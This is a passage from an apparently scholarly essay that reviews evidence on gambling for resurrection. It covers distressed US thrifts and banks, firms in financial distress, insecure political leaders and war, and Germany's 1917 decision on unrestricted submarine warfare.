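The standard account of gambling for resurrection comes mostly from American thrifts, which failed in two waves. The first followed the surge in interest rates around 1980, which left many thrifts insolvent at market prices. According to the economist George Benston, nobody knows precisely how many, because thrifts didn't record losses on assets they hadn't sold.

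Sharma reports in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* that after the failures of 1981–83, policymakers let thrifts make business and commercial property loans and buy stakes in property projects, and reduced the capital they had to hold. The industry grew quickly until 1985, mainly in these new activities, and thrifts financed more and more projects in the oil-producing states of the South and Southwest. When oil prices fell steeply in 1986, property prices there fell too, and far more thrifts failed between 1985 and 1992 than in 1981–83.

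An insolvent thrift with insured deposits and new freedom to lend had a motive and an opportunity to gamble. But newly founded thrifts, which had no old losses to win back, also joined the boom, and a healthy lender that expected oil prices to stay high might have made the same loans. Industry-wide totals don't distinguish these cases.

Comparing thrifts with different types of owners offers a better test. Stock thrifts are owned by shareholders, and mutuals by their depositors. Limited liability gives shareholders a reason to take risks at the expense of depositors or their insurer, but a mutual's owners can't profit at the depositors' expense because they are the depositors. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership put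 more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) follows two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it became a stock thrift. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

These results support the limited-liability explanation, though some managers may have chosen to convert because they already planned to take more risk. The results are weaker evidence of desperation, because if shareholders like risk whenever someone else covers the losses, stock thrifts should take more of it in good times too.

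Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, studied 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts. On most of their measures, stock thrifts increased their risk more than mutuals did between 2001 and 2006, when the industry was relatively safe. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5 per cent of stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of mutuals. The gap remained after they allowed for differences in capital, earnings, lending and local economic conditions. Construction and land development loans were the only kind of lending that predicted failure. About a quarter of the thrifts with at least 20 per cent of their assets in such loans failed.

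Balla and colleagues also point out that a mutual's managers face no threat of takeover and would lose their pay if the thrift failed. So mutuals may be cautious because their managers have secure jobs to protect, whatever their depositors would prefer.

Sharma used a 1989 policy change to test how owners respond to the cost of failure. Until then, the federal insurer could keep a failed thrift open by giving it money. The agency that replaced it could at first only sell or close failed thrifts. The change gave shareholders more to lose from failure, but the insurer would repay a mutual thrift's depositors up to the insured limit under either policy.

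After the change, stock thrifts moved towards safe securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, relative to mutuals. Sharma estimates that they would otherwise have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities. But stock thrifts also modestly increased their construction loans and direct investments in property. After 1989, stock thrifts with more capital tended to add more high-risk loans, though the relationship was weak. Option models predict that thrifts with less capital would add more.

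In theory, rescues can discourage risk by giving owners more reason to protect the business, provided they expect help after a general downturn but not after their own bad decisions. According to Sharma, the insurer often assisted thrifts without making this distinction.

### Looting instead of gambling

Akerlof and Romer offered looting as a rival explanation for the thrift failures. Unlike a gambler, who needs a bet that might succeed, a looter only needs a way to take money out of the firm before it fails.

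Suppose a thrift lends $100 million to a developer whose project will never be worth more than $70 million. The developer uses $10 million of the loan to pay the thrift's fees and the first year's interest. The thrift reports this as income, although the developer has paid none of his own money, and its owners take a $6 million dividend. When the project fails, the insurer covers the loss and the owners keep the dividend, so they would have wanted the loan even if they had known it would fail.

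Akerlof and Romer's main argument against the gambling explanation was that many thrifts did not lend as if they hoped to be repaid. An owner with one chance of survival should choose a risky bet carefully, but these thrifts kept poor loan records, failed to check what applicants told them and sometimes didn't ask for an application at all.

Dividends provide some further evidence. Balla and colleagues cite a study by Kroszner and Strahan, who found that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts paid dividends between 1979 and 1992 instead of keeping the money to rebuild their capital. The payments to shareholders in Esty's case study fit the same pattern. But dividends alone can't distinguish looting from gambling, because an owner with limited liability who sincerely hopes to win a bet also gains by taking cash out before the result is known. Loan files are more informative, because evidence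 of a careful search for a project with a large possible profit suggests gambling, while evidence that nobody cared about the project suggests looting.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Owners who are gambling to survive might stop if someone offered them a safe way to survive. Looters would refuse the offer unless the rescued firm was worth more to them than what they could take out of it.

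### What most distressed banks do

Ben-David and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether banks in trouble take more risk. They used the quarterly reports that every American commercial bank must file, covering 15,915 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. Both periods include a banking crisis. The sample excluded thrifts, the institutions that gave rise to the standard story, so the study doesn't test them directly.

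They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth of the sample on two measures at once. One was its equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, as a share of assets. The cut-off was about 6.0 per cent in the earlier decade and 7.7 per cent in the later one. The other was the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its earnings vary:

Z-score = (average return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

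For example, a bank with equity of 6 per cent, an average quarterly return of 0.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent has a Z-score of about 20. Its return would have to fall about 20 standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. A low score means the bank has low equity, erratic earnings, or both.

Between 3 and 4 per cent of the quarterly observations met both conditions. According to the paper's introduction, distress raised the chance of failure within three years by 17.8 percentage points in the earlier decade and 19.3 in the later one, from a base of roughly 2 per cent. The regressions later in the paper give increases of 21.2 and 22.6 points.

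The researchers then compared what distressed banks and other banks did over the following year.

| Change at distressed banks, relative to other banks | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014, outside the crisis years |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | up 0.8 points | up 0.8 points |
| Total assets | down 8.3% | down by a similar amount |
| Deposits | down 9.3% | down by a similar amount |
| Other debts | down 18.5% | down 20.6% |
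| Common stock | up 1.9% | up 2.7% |
| Dividends | down 25.5% | down 30.5% |

Distressed banks were losing about 7 per cent of their equity each quarter, so their capital ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing. They also closed branches, cut staff and paid slightly less interest on deposits than other banks. A bank raising money for a large gamble should have offered more interest.

The banks' assets appeared to become safer too. Earnings varied less, and Z-scores more than doubled in the earlier decade. The share of borrowers keeping up with their payments rose in the earlier decade but didn't change reliably in the later one. Loans to the banks' own executives did not increase. Banks with publicly traded shares behaved much like private ones, although their shareholders can usually spread their wealth more widely and so have less reason to fear one bank's failure.

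Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. If researchers select banks with unusually erratic earnings, many will look steadier a year later even if their managers change nothing. Ben-David and colleagues tested whether this explained the changes in the banks' balance sheets by comparing each bank with its own average over the previous five years. They could do this only for the later decade, and the reduction in debt was even larger. The increase in Z-scores deserves more caution, because they chose the banks for their low Z-scores.

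During the financial crisis, distressed banks strengthened their capital less. From 2009 to 2011, the equity ratios of those without government capital rose by only about 0.3 points relative to other banks, while the ratios of those that received it rose by about 0.8 points. The recipients' share of troubled loans also grew relative to that of other distressed banks.

Regulation seems to explain only part of the caution. After a 1991 law required early intervention, distressed banks rebuilt their capital more than 50 per cent faster than before, but this difference had disappeared by the later decade. Excluding banks under formal restrictions didn't change the result.

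### Did the gamblers drop out of the data?

A study that measures banks a year later could miss the most reckless ones, because banks that gamble and fail within the year drop out of the data. Ben-David and colleagues checked for this by looking only one quarter ahead, when fewer banks would have dropped out. The results were noisier, but similar in size once adjusted for the shorter period.

Before they failed, the failed banks had on average reduced their assets, deposits and staff, and had stopped paying dividends. Most raised no new equity, and large losses left them deeper in debt relative to their assets. In the earlier decade, the distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived. One would expect this from a bank that was gambling, but also from a bank that depositors no longer trusted.

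The researchers give three reasons why their results don't rule out an incentive to gamble. Some banks may have gambled even though the average bank did not. Banks might have cut risk further if deposit insurance had not weakened their incentive to do so. They may also have taken risks that the accounts don't show, although the researchers think it unlikely that the average bank reduced every visible risk while increasing hidden ones.

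The average could hide large differences between banks. Suppose 90 of 100 equally large distressed banks shrink by 12 per cent while the other ten grow by 30 per cent. Average assets fall by 7.8 per cent, close to what the study found. But if each of the ten growing banks eventually costs the insurer $20 million, and the others cost it $1 million each on average, the ten account for more than two-thirds of the bill. Gambling could therefore cause most of the losses even if most distressed banks are cautious.

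These banks' equity averaged 4.3 per cent of assets in the earlier decade and 5.7 per cent in the later one, so on paper most still had something to lose. More than three-quarters could expect to survive for at least three years, so most had no reason to think they faced ruin unless they gambled. The study is strong evidence about banks in serious trouble, but much weaker evidence about banks that were almost certain to close.

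In 2019, Ben-David and colleagues wrote that none of their results was consistent with gambling for resurrection. A year later they made the weaker claim that the incentive to take risks at the insurer's expense doesn't dominate the behaviour of the average distressed bank.

Other studies of troubled banks have produced mixed results. Among those that Ben-David and colleagues review, Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to move into riskier assets. Bidder, Krainer and Shapiro found that banks with heavy losses from the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their debts. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third recovered, and those banks had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. Caution may therefore have been the better strategy for survival, but not every bank adopted it.

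*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) covers about 5,000 American bank failures since the 1860s. The banks typically grew fast for years, then suffered mounting loan losses and came to rely on more expensive funding. Ordinary accounting figures predicted many of the failures well in advance, including those from before federal deposit insurance existed. This suggests that banks often take the fatal risks while they are still growing and appear healthy. Overconfidence or a general taste for risk would explain such decisions better than desperation. The expensive funding near the end has two possible explanations, since a bank may pay more because it wants to gamble or because cautious lenders have left.

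### Banks that dropped their protection in 2022

Interest rates rose sharply again in 2022, and the market value of American banks' assets fell by about $2 trillion. Banks can offset losses on bonds and fixed-rate loans with hedges such as interest-rate swaps, contracts that gain value when rates rise. In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that such hedges covered only about 6 per cent of the assets in the banking system at the end of 2021. More than three-quarters of the banks that reported on swaps used none.

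Interest rates had not yet risen, and strong and weak banks hedged to a similar extent, so the low level of hedging is not in itself a sign of desperation. The evidence from 2022 is more suggestive. During that year, banks with less capital and banks that relied more on uninsured deposits, which customers are quick to withdraw in a panic, tended to cut their hedges more than others.

Silicon Valley Bank was an extreme case. It hedged about 12 per cent of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4 per cent a year later. The duration of its assets rose from 3.7 to 5.6 years, which meant that a further rise of one percentage point in interest rates would have reduced their value by about 5.6 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent. By the autumn of 2022 the bank had unrecorded losses of $16 billion, equal to all of its core capital. It collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their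 money.

*Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023), the first version of this research, was published weeks after the collapse. It compared the banks' actions to "classic gambling for resurrection", because creditors and the federal insurer would bear most of the losses if rates kept rising. In the June 2025 revision, Granja and colleagues still use the phrase, though no longer in the title, and now "speculate" that some vulnerable banks behaved this way.

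That caution is reasonable because the data don't show that the managers expected ruin. Removing a fairly priced hedge increases variance without improving the average outcome, so it can meet that part of the definition of gambling for resurrection. But the managers may have been confident that rates would soon fall. Selling a hedge that had gained value also let a bank report a profit at once, which would have appealed to managers who wanted to reassure investors.

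Granja and colleagues also apply the phrase more widely than it is defined here. In their model, a rise in rates leaves a bank's assets worth less than its deposits, although the bank is still valuable as long as depositors stay. Its owners can pay for a hedge that would close the gap and so prevent a run. They do so only if

value of the bank to its owners if nobody runs ≥ (extra cost of the hedge ÷ probability of a run) × gap

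Suppose the gap is 10 and the hedge costs 5 per cent more than its fair price. If the chance of a run is 10 per cent, the owners will hedge only if the bank is worth at least 5 to them. If the chance is 2 per cent, the bank has to be worth at least 25. In the second case, the owners may leave the bank exposed at other people's expense because they expect it to survive, not because they are desperate.

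### Hiding losses and lending to insolvent borrowers

Banks did far more in 2022 to protect their reported capital than to protect the value of their assets. Accounting rules let a bank ignore a fall in a bond's market price if it intends and is able to hold the bond until it matures. During 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category. Granja and colleagues estimate that this let the banks avoid reporting about $175 billion in losses.

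The banks least able to wait for their bonds to mature were the most likely to move them. Only 1 per cent of banks that got less than 20 per cent of their funding from uninsured deposits moved bonds, compared with more than 10 per cent of banks that got over half their funding that way. Fragile banks were more likely to move bonds if state regulators, who tend to be more lenient, helped supervise them than if only national regulators did. The researchers warn that banks partly choose their regulators, so stricter supervision may not fully explain the difference.

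Moving a bond from one accounting category to another adds no risk, but it can give a weak bank more time while leaving it with the same exposure that caused its losses.

Loans offer a similar opportunity. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and regulators require at least 8. One borrower owes it 20 but could repay only 15. If the bank demands its money, it must record a loss of 5, and its capital falls below the minimum. If it lends the borrower another 1 to cover the interest, it can report a loan of 21 in good standing and capital that still looks adequate. If the borrower recovers, the bank has saved itself. Otherwise it is likely to lose more than 5.

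Peek and Rosengren (2005) reported in *Unnatural Selection* that in Japan in the 1990s, after share and land prices had collapsed, companies in worse financial condition were more likely to receive additional bank credit. The pattern was stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid recording losses. A bank might have good reasons to support a struggling customer, such as knowing that its problems were temporary, but that wouldn't explain why banks near the minimum did it more.

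This form of gambling is easy to overlook because the bank starts no new venture and can shrink overall while it keeps lending to its worst customers. Its share of loans in good standing may even rise, because the extra credit keeps those borrowers from missing payments. Balla and colleagues found that thrifts were more likely to fail if they reported more interest as earned but not yet received. A thrift can raise that figure by waiting to acknowledge that a borrower has stopped paying.

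Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other large borrowers after markets turned in August 2007. The refinancing postponed the banks' losses and also benefited the owners personally, so Iceland is another case in which gambling and looting are hard to separate.

### Companies without insured deposits

Ordinary companies are a useful comparison because their shareholders also have limited liability, but no government insurer guarantees their debts, so their lenders have a reason to restrain them.

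*Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) uses 40 years of data and finds evidence that distressed companies gamble. When the future is unusually uncertain, a healthy company normally does well to postpone investment until it knows more. Greater uncertainty instead led distressed companies to invest more, and their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. One would expect both results if shareholders wanted risk for its own sake. But the evidence is indirect, since total investment doesn't show how risky each project was.

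Gilje (2016) could observe risk more directly in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* because he studied oil and gas companies. Drilling an exploratory well in unproven ground is much riskier than drilling another well in a known field. As companies came closer to distress, they shifted away from exploration. The shift was largest at companies that had short-term debt or whose bank loans limited investment more strictly, so lenders probably contributed to it.

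In *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, Andrade and Kaplan (1998) examined 31 companies that had borrowed heavily to finance buyouts or similar deals and then couldn't manage their debts. They estimated that distress had cost these companies roughly 10 to 20 per cent of their value, but found no sign that the companies had made large, risky investments in response. Most had profitable underlying businesses. Such a company could carry on once creditors agreed to reduce or reschedule its debt, so its managers, unlike the owners of a worthless thrift, had an alternative to a long shot.

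Gilje's study is the most convincing of the three on whether companies choose riskier projects as they approach distress, because it requires the fewest assumptions about what counts as risk. But it covers only one industry, and companies in other industries may be able to gamble in ways that are harder for lenders to recognise than an exploratory well.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Silicon Valley Bank might have passed most of the tests that Ben-David and colleagues used. Its reported equity left out losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, and American rules treated government bonds as nearly riskless regardless of their term. A study that relies on reported capital and regulators' risk weights will detect a bank's move into speculative property, but not a bet on interest rates made with government bonds.

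The samples also differ in how close the firms were to ruin. Many thrifts in the early 1980s had no net worth left at market prices, while the average distressed commercial bank still had some equity, and Andrade and Kaplan's companies had businesses worth saving. In Chen's model, a declining agent often plays safe until the next safe step would ruin it. If real firms behave similarly, a study of all firms in difficulty will find mostly caution. To test this, researchers would need to compare firms just before and just after they lost any realistic chance of surviving without a gamble. They would need to judge that chance from market values or internal forecasts, because reported capital may be misleading.

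Control by creditors could explain much of the remaining difference between banks and oil companies. Banks typically have debts worth more than 90 per cent of their assets, compared with about half for the companies in Gilje's sample, so their shareholders have a stronger incentive to gamble. Insured depositors also have little reason to restrain a bank in the ways that lenders can restrain an oil company. If this explanation is right, gambling should be most common where creditors are insured, poorly informed or unable to act quickly.

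Silicon Valley Bank complicates the idea that uninsured creditors restrain a bank's risk-taking. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to watch it. They eventually withdrew their money fast enough to destroy the bank, but only after it had dropped its hedges and lost an amount equal to its core capital. The bank disclosed the losses in footnotes to its accounts, but the headline figures did not include them. Creditors who could have restrained the bank a year earlier either didn't read the footnotes or didn't think they mattered.

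## Statistical studies of leaders in danger of losing office or a war

Political scientists have used records of political leaders to test whether those who expect to lose power take greater risks with war. The records usually show the day a leader left office and often what happened to the leader afterwards, whereas researchers can rarely say when a bank's position became hopeless.

A convincing test would measure a leader's danger using only information from before the decision. A leader who lost a war and then fell from power may have been safe until the war began, so the fall is not evidence of earlier desperation. The test would also need to measure how widely the possible results of the leader's choice varied, because attacking a much weaker neighbour may involve little risk. Finally, it would need to account for what leaders expected to happen to them after losing office. A prime minister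 who can look forward to retirement has more to lose from a disastrous war than a dictator who expects to die in a coup.

### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, estimated how the risk of losing office affects a leader's willingness to start an international crisis by threatening or using force. Their data cover 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with a separate entry for each leader in each year. The United States therefore has two entries for 1953, one for Harry Truman and one for Dwight Eisenhower. The crisis it started with Guatemala that year is recorded only under Eisenhower, who decided to start it.

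The risk of losing office may lead leaders to start crises, but crises may also put leaders at risk, so a simple comparison of the two can't show which caused which. Chiozza and Goemans therefore first used facts about each leader and country, such as regime type and economic growth, to predict the leader's risk of losing office and likelihood of starting a crisis. They then used each prediction, instead of what actually happened, to help explain the other outcome.

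This method works only if some factors directly affect one outcome but not the other. For example, Chiozza and Goemans assumed that a leader's age affects job security but has no direct effect on the decision to start a crisis. They also assumed that the number of bordering countries affects the decision to start a crisis but has no direct effect on job security.

The table gives their estimates of the chance that a leader would start a crisis in a given year. Mixed regimes fall between autocracy and democracy, and regimes in turmoil are in transition or have lost effective central authority.

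| | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Under every type of regime, secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. We would expect the opposite if insecure leaders usually gambled by starting conflicts. Democracies started fewer crises than autocracies, but the difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans controlled for the leader's risk of losing office. They concluded that democratic leaders are more peaceful because they are easier to remove.

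For a gamble to make sense, success also has to help the leader stay in office. The same study's estimates of a leader's chance of losing office in a given year support this part of the theory.

| | At peace | After a victory | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 6.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Mixed regime | 14.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Democracy | 16.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

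A victory or a draw in a crisis roughly halved a leader's risk of losing office, and a defeat hardly changed it. But the leaders studied had chosen their crises, some perhaps only because they had enough support to survive a defeat. An insecure leader who copied them might do much worse. Full-scale war may also be more dangerous for leaders than a brief crisis. Chiozza and Goemans cite an earlier study by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson of 191 cases in which countries went to war between 1823 and 1974, which found that victory lengthened leaders' time in office but heavy battle deaths shortened it.

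The method probably exaggerates how cautious insecure leaders are. The predicted risk of losing office depended partly on whether the leader had just won, drawn or lost a crisis, and many crises ended in the year they began. A leader who started a crisis and won it within the year would therefore get a lower predicted risk for that year, which makes aggressive leaders look more secure than they were beforehand. When Chiozza and Goemans added crisis outcomes to their model of who starts crises, the estimated effect of insecurity halved, from −0.330 to −0.165 on the model's scale, but remained statistically significant.

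The study is also better at comparing ordinary leaders than at detecting desperate ones. It predicted danger from factors such as age, time in office and how long the country's leaders usually last, so it would miss a scandal or a split in the ruling party. The average democratic leader at peace had about a one in six chance of losing office in a given year. The model also assumes that greater danger always changes leaders' behavior in the same direction. If leaders grew more cautious as their position weakened and then turned reckless just before they fell, as Chen's declining agent does near catastrophe, the few reckless ones would barely affect the estimate.

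### Wars meant to distract the public

The same results bear on diversionary war, the idea that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract people from trouble at home. A leader might hope to blame a foreign enemy for failed policies, or expect citizens to rally behind the government when they feel threatened. Either benefit could come as soon as a crisis begins, whereas a leader gambling for resurrection needs the conflict to go well. Evidence that citizens don't rally is therefore not evidence against this kind of gambling.

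Chiozza and Goemans found no sign that crises rally support for leaders. Leaders who were more likely to start a crisis were also more likely to lose office. For democratic leaders at peace, the chance of losing office rose from 9 per cent when a crisis was unlikely to 34 per cent when it was likely. According to their review of earlier research, scholars had suggested almost every kind of regime as especially prone to diversionary war, but none of these suggestions had general statistical support. Studies of whether American presidents become more popular during crises had produced mixed results. Gaubatz had found in 1991 that democracies more often enter wars early in the electoral cycle, when their leaders have least reason to seek a distraction.

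Economic trouble is the usual example of something a leader would want to distract people from, but it had two opposing effects on whether leaders started crises. When growth slowed, leaders were more likely to lose office, which made them less likely to start a crisis. But among leaders with the same risk of losing office, there was a weak tendency for those with slower growth to start more crises. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a study that compared only growth and crises might wrongly conclude that the economy had no influence. The weak direct link could reflect some kind of diversion, but fear of losing office doesn't explain it.

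A leader considering a war as a distraction can stay at peace instead, and the public might blame someone else for its troubles or forget them. A leader who is already losing a war can end it only by accepting a visible defeat. Continuing the war also doesn't require finding a new opponent or justifying a new conflict. Chiozza and Goemans treated continuing a conflict as a different decision from starting one and counted only new crises, so their finding is weak evidence on whether insecure leaders prolong wars they are losing.

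### How leaders expect to lose office

The 2003 study treated a lost election and a coup as the same event. Chiozza and Goemans separated them in their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*. They argue that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have little to lose and much to gain from conflict, while the opposite is true of leaders who expect to lose office through a regular process, such as an election. The book tests this theory on more than 80 years of international conflict and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

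Chiozza and Goemans used a competing-risks model, which estimates a separate risk for each way of leaving office. Separate estimates are useful because a conflict could make a coup less likely without improving a leader's chances at the next election.

The two studies are compatible if most insecure leaders fear ordinary removal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secure leaders start a crisis in 2 per cent of years. Suppose also that insecurity lowers this rate to 0.5 per cent for the 900 of 1,000 insecure leaders who fear an election, and raises it to 4 per cent for the 100 who fear a coup. Insecure leaders as a group would then start crises in only 0.85 per cent of years, even though a minority of them take more risk. Averages for distressed banks may likewise hide a few that gamble.

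But a leader who fears a coup might also go to war because sending the army to a distant front could keep ambitious officers away from the capital. The war would then protect the leader even without a victory, so it would be less of a gamble than it appears.

Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), considered both how war affects a leader's tenure and what happens to the leader after losing office. In their model, leaders make larger concessions for peace when the result of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office and when losing office isn't very dangerous. The outcome of a war affects democratic leaders' tenure relatively little, and they usually fare better after leaving office, so compromise is less risky for them. Debs and Goemans report that the theory also successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime become involved in wars.

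This result challenges a common assumption in the models of leaders, that democracies gamble because voters reliably punish defeat. The 2003 study can't settle the matter because it estimated a single effect of defeat for all regimes. The differences it shows between regimes after a defeat come from how secure their leaders were to begin with.

Term limits offer another way to separate gambling from other motives. A president in the last permitted term is certain to leave office and cannot prolong that term by winning a war, so has no reason to gamble for resurrection. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) presents a model in which the fear of losing office restrains democratic leaders only if they can be re-elected. The model predicts that democracies with term limits will be more prone to conflict, especially during a leader's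 final term. If so, certain loss of office can increase conflict simply because the leader no longer needs voters' support.

### Leaders who keep fighting

Continuing a losing war fits what Downs and Rocke described more closely than starting a new crisis does. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans studied what happened to leaders who were losing wars between states, and how long those wars lasted. Leaders of partly repressive regimes, which allowed limited political competition, were often exiled, jailed or killed even after a modest defeat, and wars tended to last longer when such a regime was losing. This pattern fits the claim that leaders fight on when any defeat would bring severe punishment. But regime type is only a rough guide to what a leader fears, and these regimes may fight long wars for other reasons.

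Responsibility for the war is a more personal measure, because it can differ between two leaders of the same country. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during the war and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A new prime minister from the same party would normally be culpable, but one from the opposition would not. In Croco's data on 396 leaders in 85 wars, domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, but spared other leaders who lost. This supports her argument that a successor without such a connection can settle more easily.

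Croco also found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. This fits poorly with the gambling explanation, which requires the leader's choice to be no better on average than the alternative. Perhaps culpable leaders fought harder because they had more to lose. But they may also have chosen wars they expected to win, while many of their successors took over because a war was already going badly. In that case, a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the culpable leaders' success.

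For civil wars, Prorok proposed a more revealing measure, which is how often wars end in an extreme outcome. If culpable leaders prolong losing wars in the hope of turning them around, their wars should end this way more often. Suppose one group of leaders always settles for half of what it wanted, while another wins everything 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses everything. The second group does worse on average and has more variable results, as the definition of gambling for resurrection requires. Counting only victories would make the second group look more successful.

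Even clear evidence that culpable leaders fight longer wouldn't prove that they do so because they fear punishment. Leaders who start a war are probably more optimistic about it than their successors, and they may be reluctant to abandon something they have invested so much in. The politicians in the experiments by Sheffer and colleagues were especially prone to this kind of persistence, even though their careers weren't under threat. A better test would change what leaders expect to happen to them without changing how they see the war.

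Something close to this happened in 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, in London. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes, and it showed other leaders that exile might no longer protect them. Krcmaric found that before the arrest, leaders culpable for human rights violations were as likely as others to go into exile, and their civil conflicts lasted about as long. After the arrest, culpable leaders were less likely to go into exile and their civil conflicts lasted longer.

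The timing of the arrest had little to do with how any particular civil war was going, so Krcmaric's evidence about cause and effect is more persuasive than a comparison of regime types. The result supports the prediction that a safe way out makes a losing leader more willing to stop. Other things also changed in the late 1990s, although some of them, such as the 1998 agreement to create the International Criminal Court, would have added to the same fear of prosecution. It is harder to tell whether these leaders were gambling, because some may have kept fighting in the hope of winning and others to stay out of prison for another year.

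### What records of wars can miss

An opponent who recognises that a leader is desperate may try to avoid a fight. Suppose rivals offer eight out of ten desperate leaders enough to prevent a war, and the other two fight. If three out of ten secure leaders go to war, the records will show that secure leaders fight more often, even though all ten desperate leaders were willing to. The settlements in Goemans and Fey's model would have this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to examine the concessions that rivals made as well as the wars they fought.

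A losing government has good reason to tell its enemies and its own citizens that it expects to win, so its public confidence is poor evidence of what it believes. Statistical studies instead estimate leaders' expectations from regime type, predicted tenure or culpability, but two leaders who are the same on these measures may still judge their chances of survival differently.

The most serious problem for the studies of new crises is that starting a conflict is a poor measure of variance. In June 1981, three weeks before an Israeli election, Menachem Begin ordered an airstrike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility. His party narrowly won. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the 1956 attempt to regain control of the Suez Canal failed. A data set may count each of these as one use of force, but neither the count nor the result shows how much risk the leader thought he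 was taking.

Some of the largest gambles also take place within wars that have already begun, so a count of new conflicts would miss them. Goemans and Fey give massed attacks and untested weapons as examples. A long war isn't necessarily a gamble, since an army that digs in may be choosing its most predictable option. Researchers have to read war plans, staff estimates and the minutes of the meetings where leaders made these decisions to find out what range of results a leader expected.

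## Case histories of last-chance military decisions

On 9 January 1917 the German government decided that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. The decision is unusually well documented because a parliamentary inquiry published the official documents after the war and most of the men involved wrote memoirs. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects the inquiry's report and several of the memoirs.

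The law of the time required a warship to stop and search an unarmed merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to shoot or ram, so it could sink far more ships by attacking without warning. But such attacks would probably bring the United States into the war. Earlier attacks had killed hundreds of Americans, and in May 1916 Germany had promised Washington that it would follow the rules.

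### Why Germany took the risk

By the end of 1916, Ludendorff was the dominant figure at army headquarters. He wrote after the war that he had thought defeat inevitable at that point if the fighting went on. The enemy's advantage in men and weapons was growing, Britain's blockade was causing hunger in Germany, and he saw no sign that any enemy power would collapse. His superior, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, agreed, as did the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who no longer believed the army could win on land.

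Germany's rulers also feared a compromise peace. According to Goemans and Fey, the rulers were unwilling to reward workers and soldiers with political reform, so they hoped to offer them conquered land instead and make the enemy pay for the war. They expected a revolution if peace brought only higher taxes, so even a peace that the country could live with might ruin them.

Germany proposed peace talks on 12 December, and its enemies refused. On 8 January Hindenburg, Ludendorff and Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, agreed to begin the campaign. They also decided to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann Hollweg resisted. They knew the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions," Hindenburg said.

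Bethmann Hollweg had called the submarine campaign a throw of the dice with Germany's existence at stake. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, they asked where he expected to be in the autumn if Germany had not used its submarines and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace. By the time he reached headquarters on 9 January, the commanders and the Emperor had already decided. In a meeting of about half an hour, he told them that nobody could prove whether the campaign would succeed or fail, and that failure would bring the worst possible end. But he had no other route to peace to offer, so he did not advise the Emperor to overrule the military.

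These leaders expected ruin if they stayed on their current course, and chose an option with a very wide range of outcomes. Whether they were gambling for resurrection depends on how likely they thought success was. If a disappointing peace was worth 30 to Germany as a whole, a British surrender 60 and total defeat nothing, the campaign was the better choice on average only if it had more than an even chance of success. But rulers who expected to lose everything after a disappointing peace would have chosen the campaign at any odds. Goemans and Fey argue that it widened the range of outcomes without improving the average. The documents they cite show that the leaders knew the campaign might fail, but this doesn't establish that it offered no better outcome on average.

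### Did the navy believe its own forecast?

Holtzendorff (1916), in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, told Hindenburg that an unrestricted campaign would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. He compared it with a campaign that followed the existing rules but allowed submarines to sink all armed ships.

| Holtzendorff's estimates | Without warning | Under the existing rules |
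|---|---|---|
| Shipping that supplied Britain | 10.75 million tons | 10.75 million tons |
| Sunk in five months | 3 million tons | 2 million tons |
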